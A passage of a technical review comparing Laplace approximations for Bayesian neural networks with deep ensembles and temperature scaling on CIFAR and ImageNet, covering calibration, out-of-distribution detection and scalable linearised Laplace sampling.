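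Ashukha and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on ImageNet. Test-time augmentation gives each ensemble member a different random crop of the image, possibly mirrored. It made deep ensembles more accurate but raised their NLL, because strong cropping made a nearly correct temperature unsuitable. After temperature fitting, augmentation lowered the NLL of a 50-network ensemble from 0.788 to 0.739. On CIFAR-100, temperature fitting moved deep ensembles into first place for VGG16 and the WideResNet.

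Their remedy is to compare methods by NLL at the best temperature:

$$\text{NLL}^{*} = \min_{T > 0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x_n)}{T}\right)_{y_n}$$

For a method that averages probabilities, the logarithms of the averages can serve as the logits $z$, since softmax turns them back into the same probabilities.

Fitting $T$ requires labelled images that the network has not trained on, and CIFAR-100 comes with only a training set and a test set. Holding back part of the training set would produce weaker networks that can't be compared with published ones. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the 10,000 test images at random into two halves, fitted $T$ on one half and computed the NLL on the other, then swapped the halves. They averaged the results over five random splits and called the procedure test-time cross-validation. No image's label affects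 the temperature used to score that image, and repeating the split reduces the noise from scoring only half of the images at a time.

### What remains of Laplace's advantage

These are the CIFAR-100 NLLs at the best temperature. The numbers in the column headings are the numbers of weight samples or networks averaged.

| Network | Single network | Laplace, 1 | Laplace, 5 | Laplace, 10 | Laplace, 100 | Ensemble, 5 | Ensemble, 10 | Ensemble, 100 |
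|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.087 | 1.174 | 1.089 | 1.069 | 1.050 | 0.840 | 0.794 | 0.723 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.848 | 0.948 | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.675 | 0.638 | 0.594 |
| ResNet-164 | 0.817 | 0.902 | 0.813 | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.647 | 0.615 | 0.574 |
| WideResNet | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.803 | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.571 |

A single draw from the Laplace posterior predicts worse than the MAP network on all four architectures, and Laplace needs five to ten passes per image to match the MAP network. With 100 passes, its NLL is lower than the MAP network's by 0.036 to 0.045 on VGG16 and the two ResNets, which is 15% to 26% of the improvement from a five-network ensemble. On the WideResNet it is lower by 0.008, less than the reported spread of 0.010 in the MAP network's NLL.

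Ashukha and colleagues conclude that, after temperature fitting, ordinary networks in most cases match dropout, SVI and Laplace on the two ResNets and the WideResNet. This agrees with the WideResNet results for Laplace and with CIFAR-10, where 100 samples lowered the NLL by at most 0.004 on those three designs. It is less accurate for the ResNets on CIFAR-100, where a small but real gain remains. The paper tabulates NLLs only after fitting and shows the earlier values in a chart, so the share of Laplace's original advantage that disappeared can't be calculated exactly. On ImageNet almost no gain remained, with an NLL of 0.934 for 50 Laplace samples and 0.938 for the single network.

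In Pal and Rai's test, which used no fitted temperature, last-layer Laplace lowered the NLL of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 by 0.121. But the MAP network was overconfident by about 11 percentage points, and a single temperature would have corrected much of that. The drop in NLL is therefore weak evidence that the weight uncertainty itself was useful.

Laplace also did little for accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues report these error rates on CIFAR-100:

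| Network | Single network | Laplace, 100 | Ensemble, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25.44% | 25.70% | 21.60% |
| ResNet-110 | 22.66% | 22.14% | 18.30% |
| ResNet-164 | 21.39% | 21.03% | 17.53% |
| WideResNet | 19.31% | 19.43% | 16.55% |

The ensembles' error rates were 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points lower than those of the single networks. Much of their advantage in NLL therefore comes from predicting the right class more often, which changing a single network's temperature cannot achieve.

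Test-time augmentation is a simpler way to improve the ResNets. It runs one ordinary network on many random crops and reflections of the same image. With 100 of these, the single ResNet-110 reached an NLL of 0.775, compared with 0.812 for 100 Laplace samples, which take the same number of passes. Combining Laplace with augmentation gave 0.766, so Laplace's lead over the single network shrank from 0.036 without augmentation to 0.009 with it.

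### Counting in independently trained networks

An NLL gain of 0.04 is hard to judge without knowing what else would produce it. The deep ensemble equivalent converts it into a number of networks, namely the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well. If a method averages $k$ samples,

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\big\{\, \ell \ge 1 \;:\; \text{NLL}^{*}_{\text{ensemble}}(\ell) \le \text{NLL}^{*}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\big\}$$

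with straight-line interpolation between whole numbers of networks. In an example from Ashukha and colleagues, a method that averages 100 networks and scores 5.0 performs only as well as five independently trained ones.

The 110-layer ResNet shows how the interpolation works. One network has an NLL of about 0.847 and 100 Laplace samples have 0.812. The published equivalent of 1.4 means that Laplace covers about 40% of the distance from one network to two, which puts the two-network ensemble at roughly 0.76. The equivalents for 100 samples on CIFAR-100 were:

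| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC Laplace | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SVI | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| SWAG | 5.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Snapshot ensembles | 26.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 28.2 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

An ensemble of two networks beats 100 Laplace samples on every architecture, with a fiftieth of the forward passes per image. It needs a second training run, which the score doesn't count. A Laplace approximation equivalent to 1.4 networks may still be worth having for someone who has one trained network and can't train another.

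The scale is also uneven. On the WideResNet, going from one network to five lowers the NLL by 0.174, while going from ten to 100 lowers it by only 0.024. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD differ there by 1.2 networks but by 0.001 in NLL. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, studied this flattening and identified conditions under which the NLL at the best temperature follows a power law in the number of networks. Because the scale has a minimum of 1, it also hides results that are worse than a single network. On VGG16, one Laplace sample has an NLL of 1.174 and the single network has 1.087, but both have an equivalent of 1.0.

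Ashukha and colleagues explain the ranking by how much of the loss surface each method explores. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD can move between separate solutions during training, whereas Laplace, SVI and dropout stay near one. But SWAG also places a Gaussian around one solution, and it was equivalent to an ensemble of 3.6 to 6.0 networks, so staying near one solution cannot fully explain Laplace's low score. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that a set of snapshots captures the local shape of the loss better than one does, and that a better single-snapshot approximation should be able to match SWAG. The centre of the Gaussian may also matter, since SWAG uses an average of weights from many epochs and had an error rate of 17.08% on the WideResNet, more than two percentage points below Laplace's.

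### Detecting a model's own errors

A small example shows why Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing models by the AUROC for detecting their own errors. Suppose a network has confidences of 0.95, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 on five images and is right only on the first and third. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 0.83. A second network has the same confidences but is also right on the last two images. Its only error has a confidence of 0.8, and only one of its four correct predictions has a higher confidence. Its AUROC is therefore 0.25, although its accuracy is 80%, compared with 40% for the first network.

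Accuracy-rejection curves avoid this. They show the accuracy on the remaining images after a classifier discards a given number of its least confident predictions. The second network leads by 80% to 40% with no image discarded and by 75% to 50% with one discarded, and the networks are level with two or more discarded. Discarding a fixed number of images is also better than discarding everything below a fixed confidence, which would leave different numbers of images for networks with different temperatures.

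The problem is usually mild when a paper compares a MAP network with a Laplace approximation built on it, since both make nearly the same errors. It is serious when a paper compares Laplace with a deep ensemble whose error rate is several percentage points lower.

### Where the argument stops

Ashukha and colleagues deliberately left out corrupted and unfamiliar images. They fitted the temperature on one half of the clean test images and scored on the other. Both halves come from the same source, so the fitted temperature suits both. On corrupted images the same temperature can be too low, as in the 2019 comparison.

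A fair test on corrupted images has to fit each method's temperature on clean images and keep it fixed. Fitting on clean images brings the earlier 0.9 and 0.6 forecasters to a confidence of 0.8. Keeping those temperatures on corrupted images, where both forecasters are right half the time, gives each an NLL of 3.21. Refitting on corrupted images lowers it to 2.99, but a forecaster that lowers its own confidence on those images also scores 2.99. Refitting for every corruption would therefore remove any credit for adapting to the images, which is the main thing a Laplace approximation is supposed to add under shift.

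The results also apply only to the version of Laplace that runs the original network with sampled weights. This causes underfitting, which linearisation removes, and the poor scores for single samples are consistent with that. Tuning the noise scale limits the underfitting by keeping the samples close to the MAP weights, but averaging samples that barely differ from the MAP network helps little. This may be why the WideResNet, with by far the smallest scale, gained almost nothing. Linearised Laplace keeps the MAP logits as its mean however wide the Gaussian is, so it avoids this trade-off and could do better than these figures suggest.

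## Last-layer Laplace on corrupted CIFAR-10: the 2021 Laplace Redux experiments

Last-layer Laplace is less prone to the underfitting that probably worsened the results of the version in the 2020 comparison. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues tested it on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images against methods that need far more computation. They argued that Laplace had been neglected because researchers wrongly thought it computationally demanding, hard to program and inaccurate, and they released their laplace package to make it easy to use. Last-layer Laplace has since become a standard baseline. For example, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) applies the package to networks that classify sleep recordings.

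### The search over four choices

Anyone applying Laplace has to decide which weights the Gaussian covers, how to approximate the curvature, how to set the prior precision and how to compute predictions. Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these choices on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, omitting some they had found not to work. For CIFAR-10, they plotted accuracy on clean images against the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images from SVHN (house numbers), LSUN (classrooms) and CIFAR-100.

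Applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer of an already trained network usually worked better than applying it to all the weights, because it underfitted less. It also took much less computation.

More detailed curvature matrices generally gave better results, and the diagonal approximation did significantly worse than KFAC. The search also compared the GGN with the empirical Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients of the loss at the actual training labels:

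$$F_{\text{emp}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top, \qquad g_n = \nabla_\theta \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)\big|_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}$$

With two classes and one logit, an image whose true class has probability $p$ contributes in proportion to $p(1-p)$ to the GGN and $(1-p)^2$ to the empirical Fisher. At $p = 0.99$ these factors are 0.0099 and 0.0001. The empirical Fisher factor is larger for the rare image that the network confidently misclassifies. At $p = 0.01$ the factors are 0.0099 and 0.98. The two matrices are equal on average if the network's confidence matches its accuracy on its training images. A large network that classifies nearly all of them correctly is usually more accurate than confident, so the empirical Fisher is smaller and, at the same prior precision, gives a wider Gaussian. In the search, the GGN tended to do better on clean images and the empirical Fisher at detecting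 unfamiliar ones.

The prior precision can be tuned after training, or during training by maximising the marginal likelihood while the weights are still changing. Tuning during training worked reliably only with a Gaussian over all the weights. On CIFAR-10, it performed as well as tuning afterwards when training used the usual random crops and reflections, and better when training did not use them and good training settings were not known in advance.

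Daxberger and colleagues preferred the probit approximation for last-layer predictions. Monte Carlo averaging was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar images but took more computation. The Laplace bridge was usually worse.

### The default and the shift-selected version

Daxberger and colleagues chose two versions for their main tests. The default applies KFAC to the GGN of the last layer, sets the prior precision by marginal likelihood after training, and predicts with the probit approximation. The other, which they call LA*, was the most robust to distribution shift in their search. It also uses the last layer and the probit approximation, but with the full empirical Fisher matrix.

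The full matrix is practical here because CIFAR-10 has few classes. The network was a WideResNet-16-4, whose last layer maps 256 features to ten logits and has 2,570 weights and biases. The full matrix therefore has 6.6 million entries and takes up 26 megabytes at four bytes each. With 100 classes, it would have 660 million entries and take up 2.6 gigabytes, while the two KFAC matrices would have about 76,000 entries in total.

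### Clean and corrupted images

The comparison included the MAP network, a deep ensemble of five networks, variational Bayes (the same approach as SVI), SWAG, and cyclical stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which saves approximate posterior samples during one training run. Daxberger and colleagues plot NLL and ECE at each corruption severity but don't print the values, so the results are best used to rank the methods.

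On clean CIFAR-10, default Laplace had the lowest ECE of all the methods and kept the accuracy of the MAP network, while variational Bayes and the Monte Carlo method lost accuracy. On corrupted images, every Bayesian method clearly improved on the MAP network. Default Laplace was competitive with the ensemble, and LA* did best, though LA* was slightly less well calibrated on clean images.

Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with the same network design in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. Last-layer Laplace on one network had better NLL and ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 than an ensemble of five networks. In the 2019 comparison, last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference had hardly helped. Eschenhagen and colleagues suggest that Laplace does better than the variational method because it leaves training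 unchanged. Applying Laplace to each of the five networks and averaging their predictions gave the best scores at every severity, so using several networks still helped.

The low ECE on clean images may partly come from two errors that cancel. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022), in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied last-layer Laplace with the exact Hessian to a WideResNet-16-4 on clean CIFAR-10. The NLL was 0.161 with either 10,000 Monte Carlo samples or the probit approximation, but the ECE was 0.049 with sampling and 0.038 with probit. On Fashion-MNIST, the ECE was 0.105 with sampling and 0.033 with probit. They explain that Laplace often makes large networks underconfident, while the probit approximation ignores the covariances between logits and tends to raise confidence again. A good ECE from Laplace with the probit approximation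 is therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian has the right width.

### Time and memory

The measurements support the claim that last-layer Laplace needs little time and memory. Eschenhagen and colleagues reported the times below for a wide residual network and the CIFAR-10 test set on one graphics card. Both papers report the same memory figures.

| Method | Memory | Fitting after training | Predicting the test set |
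|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 11 MB | none | 1.17 s |
| Last-layer KFAC Laplace | 12 MB | 42.6 s | 1.14 s |
| Deep ensemble of five | 55 MB | none | 3.80 s |
| SWAG | 440 MB | 1,311 s | 21.9 s |

The fitting time for Laplace includes tuning the prior precision. The table excludes ordinary training, which the ensemble needs five times. Daxberger and colleagues also report 22 megabytes for variational Bayes and 132 for the Monte Carlo method. Replacing the probit formula with samples of the logits made Laplace predictions about 20% slower, but they were still much faster than those of the other Bayesian methods.

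Anyone with a trained network can therefore try default Laplace in under a minute. Temperature scaling is about as quick, but Daxberger and colleagues did not include it in the corrupted CIFAR-10 comparison. They tested it only on field data, where they found Laplace competitive with it.

### Lower confidence without better detection

Daxberger and colleagues also measured average confidence on unfamiliar images and the AUROC for distinguishing them from familiar ones. They averaged both measures over three unfamiliar datasets.

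| Method | CIFAR-10 confidence | CIFAR-10 AUROC | MNIST confidence | MNIST AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.761 | 0.921 | 0.750 | 0.965 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.654 | 0.940 | 0.657 | 0.975 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.588 | 0.887 | 0.732 | 0.958 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.694 | 0.906 | 0.692 | 0.961 |
| SWAG | 0.681 | 0.913 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Default Laplace | 0.690 | 0.922 | 0.675 | 0.962 |
| LA* | 0.557 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.964 |

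On CIFAR-10, LA* cut confidence on unfamiliar images by 0.204 but raised AUROC by only 0.003, less than the reported error of 0.005. The ensemble cut confidence by about half as much but raised AUROC by 0.019. Variational Bayes had the second-lowest confidence and the worst AUROC, so low confidence on unfamiliar images is a poor indicator of how well a method recognises them.

A fixed temperature can produce the same pattern. If a two-class network had a confidence of 0.999 on familiar images and 0.9 on unfamiliar ones, a temperature of 2 would lower these to 0.969 and 0.75. The gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.22, but the order of the images, and so the AUROC, would stay the same. The probit approximation in effect gives each image its own temperature, which improves AUROC only if the temperatures are higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones with similar logits. The nearly unchanged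 AUROC suggests that the variances added little information beyond the MAP network's confidence.

The formula for the variance shows why this can happen. With last-layer KFAC, the variance of the logit for class $c$ is

$$v_c(x) = U_{cc}\;\phi(x)^\top V \phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features entering the last layer, and $U$ and $V$ are the inverses of the two KFAC matrices after adding the prior. The image affects the variance only through its features. If the earlier layers give a house number the features of a cat, its logits and their variances will be those of a cat.

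The variance can even be smaller on an unfamiliar image if its features are smaller. Ignoring biases, halving all the features halves the logits and cuts their variances to a quarter. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 0 and variances of 8, this would lower the probit divisor from 2.04 to 1.34, so Laplace would soften the probabilities less.

Eschenhagen and colleagues tuned the prior precision differently, and last-layer Laplace did somewhat better at detection in their experiments. Averaged over the same three datasets, confidence fell from 0.761 to 0.599 and AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.933, which is over half of the ensemble's gain. Most of the improvement came from house numbers and classrooms. The result for house numbers varied a lot between training runs, with standard errors above 0.01.

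### Better scores under shift for worse clean calibration

Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge that LA* sacrifices calibration on clean images for robustness. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often shifted images occur. Of the earlier forecasters with fixed confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the one with 0.6 has the lower average NLL once about 9% of the images are corrupted. The default is the better choice for someone who expects almost no corruption.

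The comparison also favours LA*, since Daxberger and colleagues chose it for its robustness to shift and then tested it under shift, while the rival methods ran with the settings recommended in their original papers. To give the MAP network an equal chance, they would have had to choose a temperature for it based on its scores on corrupted images. The LA* results show that a last-layer Gaussian can soften predictions enough for corrupted CIFAR-10, but not that someone with only clean images would have picked this version. Selecting it on the four extra corruption types and testing it on the main 15 would have been fairer, although the two sets contain similar kinds of corruption.

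Eschenhagen and colleagues chose the prior precision using only 2,000 clean test images. They took the smallest value that kept average confidence at or above 0.94, just below the MAP network's accuracy. This softens predictions as far as possible without making them clearly underconfident on clean images. Average confidence on clean images fell from 0.972 to 0.941, with an accuracy of about 0.948. The method still beat the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10, so good results under shift did not require selection on shifted data. A single temperature could also have lowered clean confidence to 0.94, but they did not test one.

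### From ten classes to a hundred

Daxberger and colleagues reported corrupted-image results only for ten classes, and last-layer Laplace's lead over ensembles did not hold on a larger problem. On corrupted ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Eschenhagen and colleagues found that last-layer Laplace improved on the MAP network in NLL and ECE, but an ensemble of only three networks had a better NLL. The ensemble was also better calibrated at low severities.

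In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) trained the WideResNet-16-4 on both CIFAR datasets. They used a diagonal Laplace approximation over all layers, so their results are only indirect evidence about the last-layer version. The final columns give the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

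| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-10 false acceptances | CIFAR-100 false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 0.100 | 0.143 | 52.4% | 81.0% |
| Laplace | 0.075 | 0.083 | 53.6% | 81.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.045 | 0.019 | 32.3% | 73.3% |

On clean CIFAR-100, Laplace removed over 40% of the calibration error, but the ensemble removed most of it and was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than Laplace. Laplace did not improve detection on either dataset, but detection improved greatly when Kristiadi and colleagues trained the network with an extra "none of these" class, using other photographs as examples. With Laplace applied to this network, false acceptances on CIFAR-100 fell to 47.4%.

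The ECE values in Laplace Redux are safe to compare only with each other. On MNIST, Laplace Redux reports an ECE of 0.064 for a MAP network with 99.4% accuracy. The usual ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the average gap between confidence and 1. Eschenhagen and colleagues found an average confidence of 99.4% for a similar network, and if the MAP network's was the same, this limit would be about 0.012.

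*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares a newer Laplace variant with a temperature-scaled MAP network on corrupted CIFAR-100. The MAP network had the lower NLL at every severity, while ECE and Brier scores were close. The variant fell further behind deep ensembles at the highest severity, whereas LA* had outperformed the ensemble on CIFAR-10. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that, with 100 classes, temperature scaling often improved on uncorrected probabilities, but its calibration became much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

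## Linearised Laplace over all weights of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100

Last-layer Laplace treats a network's features as certain, and KFAC over all layers omits covariance between weights in different layers. Antorán and colleagues avoided both simplifications for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100, and tested their approximation on clean and corrupted images. An ensemble of five networks gave better probabilities on clean images, but their Laplace approximation had lower NLL under strong corruption. Last-layer Laplace did about as well as their approximation. Antorán and colleagues did not fit a temperature for any method.

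### Eleven million weights and five million logits

Linearisation turns the network into a linear model with 11 million coefficients, whose covariance matrix has 121 trillion entries. A linear model can also be solved in terms of its outputs, here the 100 logits for each of 50,000 training images. The matrix is then 5 million by 5 million, which would still take up 100 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

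Prediction is also difficult because the logit covariance $V(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$ requires a Jacobian for each test image. Each Jacobian has 1.1 billion entries and takes 100 backward passes to compute.

Antorán and colleagues avoid building any of these matrices by drawing sample weight vectors from the Gaussian and estimating everything else from the samples. Storing 64 samples takes 2.8 gigabytes. The computation uses the Jacobian only in products with vectors, such as $J(x)z$, which gives the change in the logits when the weights move by $z$. Computing this product takes about as much time and memory as running the network once and doesn't require storing $J(x)$.

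### Drawing a sample by minimising a loss

The standard way to sample from a Gaussian requires its covariance matrix. The alternative, called sample-then-optimise, is to fit the linear model to random noise. Let $z$ be a shift away from the MAP weights. The loss is

$$L(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(J_n z - \varepsilon_n)^\top \Lambda_n (J_n z - \varepsilon_n) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z - z_0\rVert^2$$

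The target $\varepsilon_n$ for each training image is Gaussian noise whose covariance is the inverse of $\Lambda_n$, and $z_0$ is a random draw from the prior. Setting the gradient to zero gives the minimum:

$$\zeta = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\Big(\lambda z_0 + \sum_{n} J_n^\top \Lambda_n \varepsilon_n\Big)$$

The bracket is a Gaussian vector with covariance $G + \lambda I$. Multiplying it by the inverse of that matrix gives a vector with covariance $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the Laplace covariance $\Sigma$. For a single weight with $G = 24$ and $\lambda = 1$, the bracket has variance 25. Dividing the bracket by 25 gives a variance of $25/625 = 0.04$, the inverse of the curvature of 25. Each new draw of the noise gives another independent sample.

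The loss is quadratic and has a single minimum, so stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can find it. But the targets are pure noise, and each small batch of images pulls the solution in a different direction. Antorán and colleagues therefore move the noise into the penalty:

$$L'(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z^\top J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n z + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z - \tilde z\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde z = z_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{n} J_n^\top \Lambda_n \varepsilon_n$$

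Multiplying out the squares shows that $L$ and $L'$ differ only by a constant, so they have the same minimiser. The algorithm computes $\tilde z$ once and can then calculate the gradient of the penalty exactly at every step. It only has to estimate the first term, which no longer contains random targets, from batches. It can also draw the products $\Lambda_n \varepsilon_n$ directly, because they are Gaussian with covariance $\Lambda_n$. This avoids inverting $\Lambda_n$, which has no inverse for softmax because adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

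Antorán and colleagues prove that $L'$ gives less noisy gradients than $L$ at the start of the optimisation. At the minimum, its gradients are less noisy if $2\lambda\gamma$ exceeds the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$, where $\gamma$ is the number of directions in weight space that the data determine well. This condition held on CIFAR-100, where $2\lambda\gamma$ was about 14 million and the sum was about 11 million. The condition failed on a small MNIST network, but $L'$ still produced more accurate samples than $L$, even with batches a sixteenth of the size.

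Experiments on MNIST also compared sampling with exact linearised Laplace, using networks of 15,000 to 46,000 weights, for which the full covariance matrix fits in memory. Predictions from 64 samples were closer to the exact ones than predictions from KFAC or a diagonal matrix. KFAC became less accurate as the networks grew, while sampling became more accurate.

In practice the optimisation stops before it reaches the minimum. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors Using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lin et al., 2023) analysed the resulting error for Gaussian processes, which are closely related to linear models. The predictive distributions were close to the exact ones both in regions with plentiful data and in regions far from any data. Corrupted photographs may well fall between these regions, where there is less assurance that the approximation is accurate.

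### Choosing the prior precision from the samples

Marginal likelihood is highest when $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ equals the sum of $g_i/(g_i+\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues of $G$. This sum is $\gamma$, the effective dimension. Computing it from the eigenvalues is impossible at this size, but it can also be written as an average over posterior samples:

$$\gamma = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} (J_n\zeta)^\top \Lambda_n (J_n\zeta)\Big]$$

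In the one-weight example, this gives $24 \times 0.04 = 0.96$, which equals $24/25$. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights $\bar\theta$ that minimise the training loss of the linearised network, including the penalty.
2. Draw a few samples $\zeta$ and estimate $\gamma$ from them.
3. Set the prior precision to $\gamma/\lVert\bar\theta\rVert^2$.

The last step is an update rule that David MacKay proposed in 1992. The whole loop is a form of expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating a posterior and improving its settings. In linear regression, such a loop can be guaranteed never to lower the marginal likelihood, but this guarantee does not hold for softmax classification.

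Very few samples are enough because $\gamma$ is estimated from how the samples change the outputs. In a test on a network with 2,700 weights, Antorán and colleagues compared this estimate with one based on the lengths of the weight samples. With eight samples each, the first estimate had a variance of 9 and the second had a variance of 654. The second was also sometimes negative, which is impossible because $\gamma$ is a number of directions. On CIFAR-100, the loop settled within six rounds even with one sample.

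### The g-prior

Networks with batch normalisation need one more correction. A batch-normalisation layer divides each signal by its standard deviation, so multiplying all the weights in the preceding layer by 10 does not change the network's function. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), the paper's first author, works out the consequences in a doctoral thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*.

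The training loss has no minimum, because shrinking the normalised weights always lowers the weight-decay penalty without changing the fit. The MAP weights are therefore not a peak of the posterior, although the derivation of Laplace assumes they are. The linearised network's loss does have a unique minimum, $\bar\theta$, so the algorithm computes it separately, but still uses the logits of the MAP network as the mean prediction. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, choosing a single prior precision with $\bar\theta$ instead of the trained weights lowered the NLL from 0.570 to 0.190, and simplifying the linearised model lowered it further to 0.112.

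The other consequence is that the variance of the logits depends on the scale of the normalised weights, which has no effect on the network's function. Suppose a logit changes at a rate of 1 with one such weight, and the data provide a curvature of 10 for it. With $\lambda = 1$, and ignoring all other weights, this weight contributes $1/(10+1) = 0.091$ to the variance. Making the weights in its layer ten times larger reduces the rate to 0.1 and the curvature to 0.1, so the contribution falls to $0.01/(0.1+1) = 0.009$. The final scale of the weights depends on the learning rate and the batch size, so these would affect the stated uncertainty for no good reason.

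The remedy is a diagonal version of the g-prior, which Arnold Zellner introduced for linear regression in 1986. It gives each weight a prior precision in proportion to the curvature that the data provide for that weight:

$$\text{prior precision of weight } i = \alpha\, G_{ii}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the weight in the example contributes $1/(10+10) = 0.05$ before the rescaling and $0.01/(0.1+0.1) = 0.05$ after it. The scale cancels for every value of $\alpha$. It also cancels in the rescaling of ReLU units that Pal and Rai studied, since that too multiplies individual weights by constants. Only $\alpha$ remains to be chosen, and the update becomes

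$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\sum_i G_{ii}\,\bar\theta_i^{\,2}}$$

which is $\gamma/\lVert\bar\theta\rVert^2$ for weights measured in rescaled units. The curvatures $G_{ii}$ require no separate calculation, because the average squares of the random vectors $\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_n\varepsilon_n$, which the algorithm already needs for sampling, are estimates of them.

A separate prior precision for each layer also removes the dependence on scale, but only once every precision has reached its best value. On MNIST, the precisions did not all reach their best values within 15 rounds, even with the exact covariance. They kept growing in every layer except the last, gradually removing the uncertainty in those layers. The features entering the last layer were enough to explain the training labels.

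### Values and computing time on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, $\alpha$ settled near 10,000 and $\gamma$ near 700. In rescaled units, the data provide a curvature of 1 for each weight taken alone, so the prior is about 10,000 times as strong as the data for any single weight. The data constrain the network mainly along about 700 of its 11 million directions, each of which combines many weights. Because $\alpha$ multiplies each weight's own curvature, it is not comparable with the $\lambda$ values that other studies report.

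One round with two samples took 45 minutes on an A100 graphics card, compared with 20 minutes for a round with KFAC. Antorán and colleagues ran eight rounds with six samples each and then drew 64 new samples for prediction. Antorán Cabiscol estimates that seven such rounds require about as many Jacobian products as training five networks, so fitting the method takes roughly as much computation as training a five-network ensemble. Prediction takes more computation than with the ensemble, because each image requires 64 Jacobian products instead of five forward passes. In the 2021 experiments, fitting last-layer Laplace to a smaller network took under a minute.

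### Results on clean images

The comparison includes the MAP network, an ensemble of five networks and KFAC Laplace over all layers. An appendix adds diagonal Laplace, last-layer KFAC Laplace and subnetwork Laplace, which uses a selected subset of the weights. The table gives NLLs on clean images. The first row is the usual NLL, and the other rows are joint NLLs for groups containing two to five different images, with repeats.

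| Different images | MAP | Ensemble | KFAC | Sampled | Last-layer KFAC | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 13.97 | 6.86 | 4.92 | 5.14 | 5.41 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 27.89 | 14.17 | 10.83 | 10.77 | 11.15 | 16.59 |
| 4 | 41.83 | 22.29 | 19.02 | 18.04 | 18.21 | 25.47 |
| 5 | 55.89 | 31.07 | 29.40 | 26.75 | 26.50 | 34.91 |

For single images, the sampled method closed about two-thirds of the gap between the MAP network and the ensemble. Last-layer KFAC closed as much of the gap with a Gaussian over 51,200 weights, less than 0.5% of the total. The reported errors were 0.01 for both methods.

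Antorán and colleagues tuned the prior precision for last-layer KFAC and the subnetwork method on 50 labelled test images, which helped these two methods, and scored them on the other 9,950. The sampled method and all-layer KFAC used only training images. Choosing a better subset of weights might also improve the subnetwork method. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, Raha and colleagues found selection rules that brought predictions about ten times closer to those of full Laplace than simpler rules based on a diagonal matrix did.

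The MAP network's NLL of 1.40 is high. Pal and Rai's ResNet-50 had an NLL of 0.880 on the same dataset, also without a fitted temperature. Antorán and colleagues found the MAP network overconfident, so any method that lowered its confidence could improve the NLL substantially. Linearised Laplace keeps the MAP logits as its means, so its gain must come almost entirely from changed confidence.

### Why KFAC can look worse than the MAP network

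The NLLs in the table come from Monte Carlo averaging over the logits, and KFAC's is 0.28 lower than the MAP network's. With the probit approximation, which Antorán and colleagues used for their corruption charts, KFAC does worse than the MAP network on clean images. The probit approximation must therefore have raised KFAC's NLL above the MAP network's 1.40 for the same network and Gaussian.

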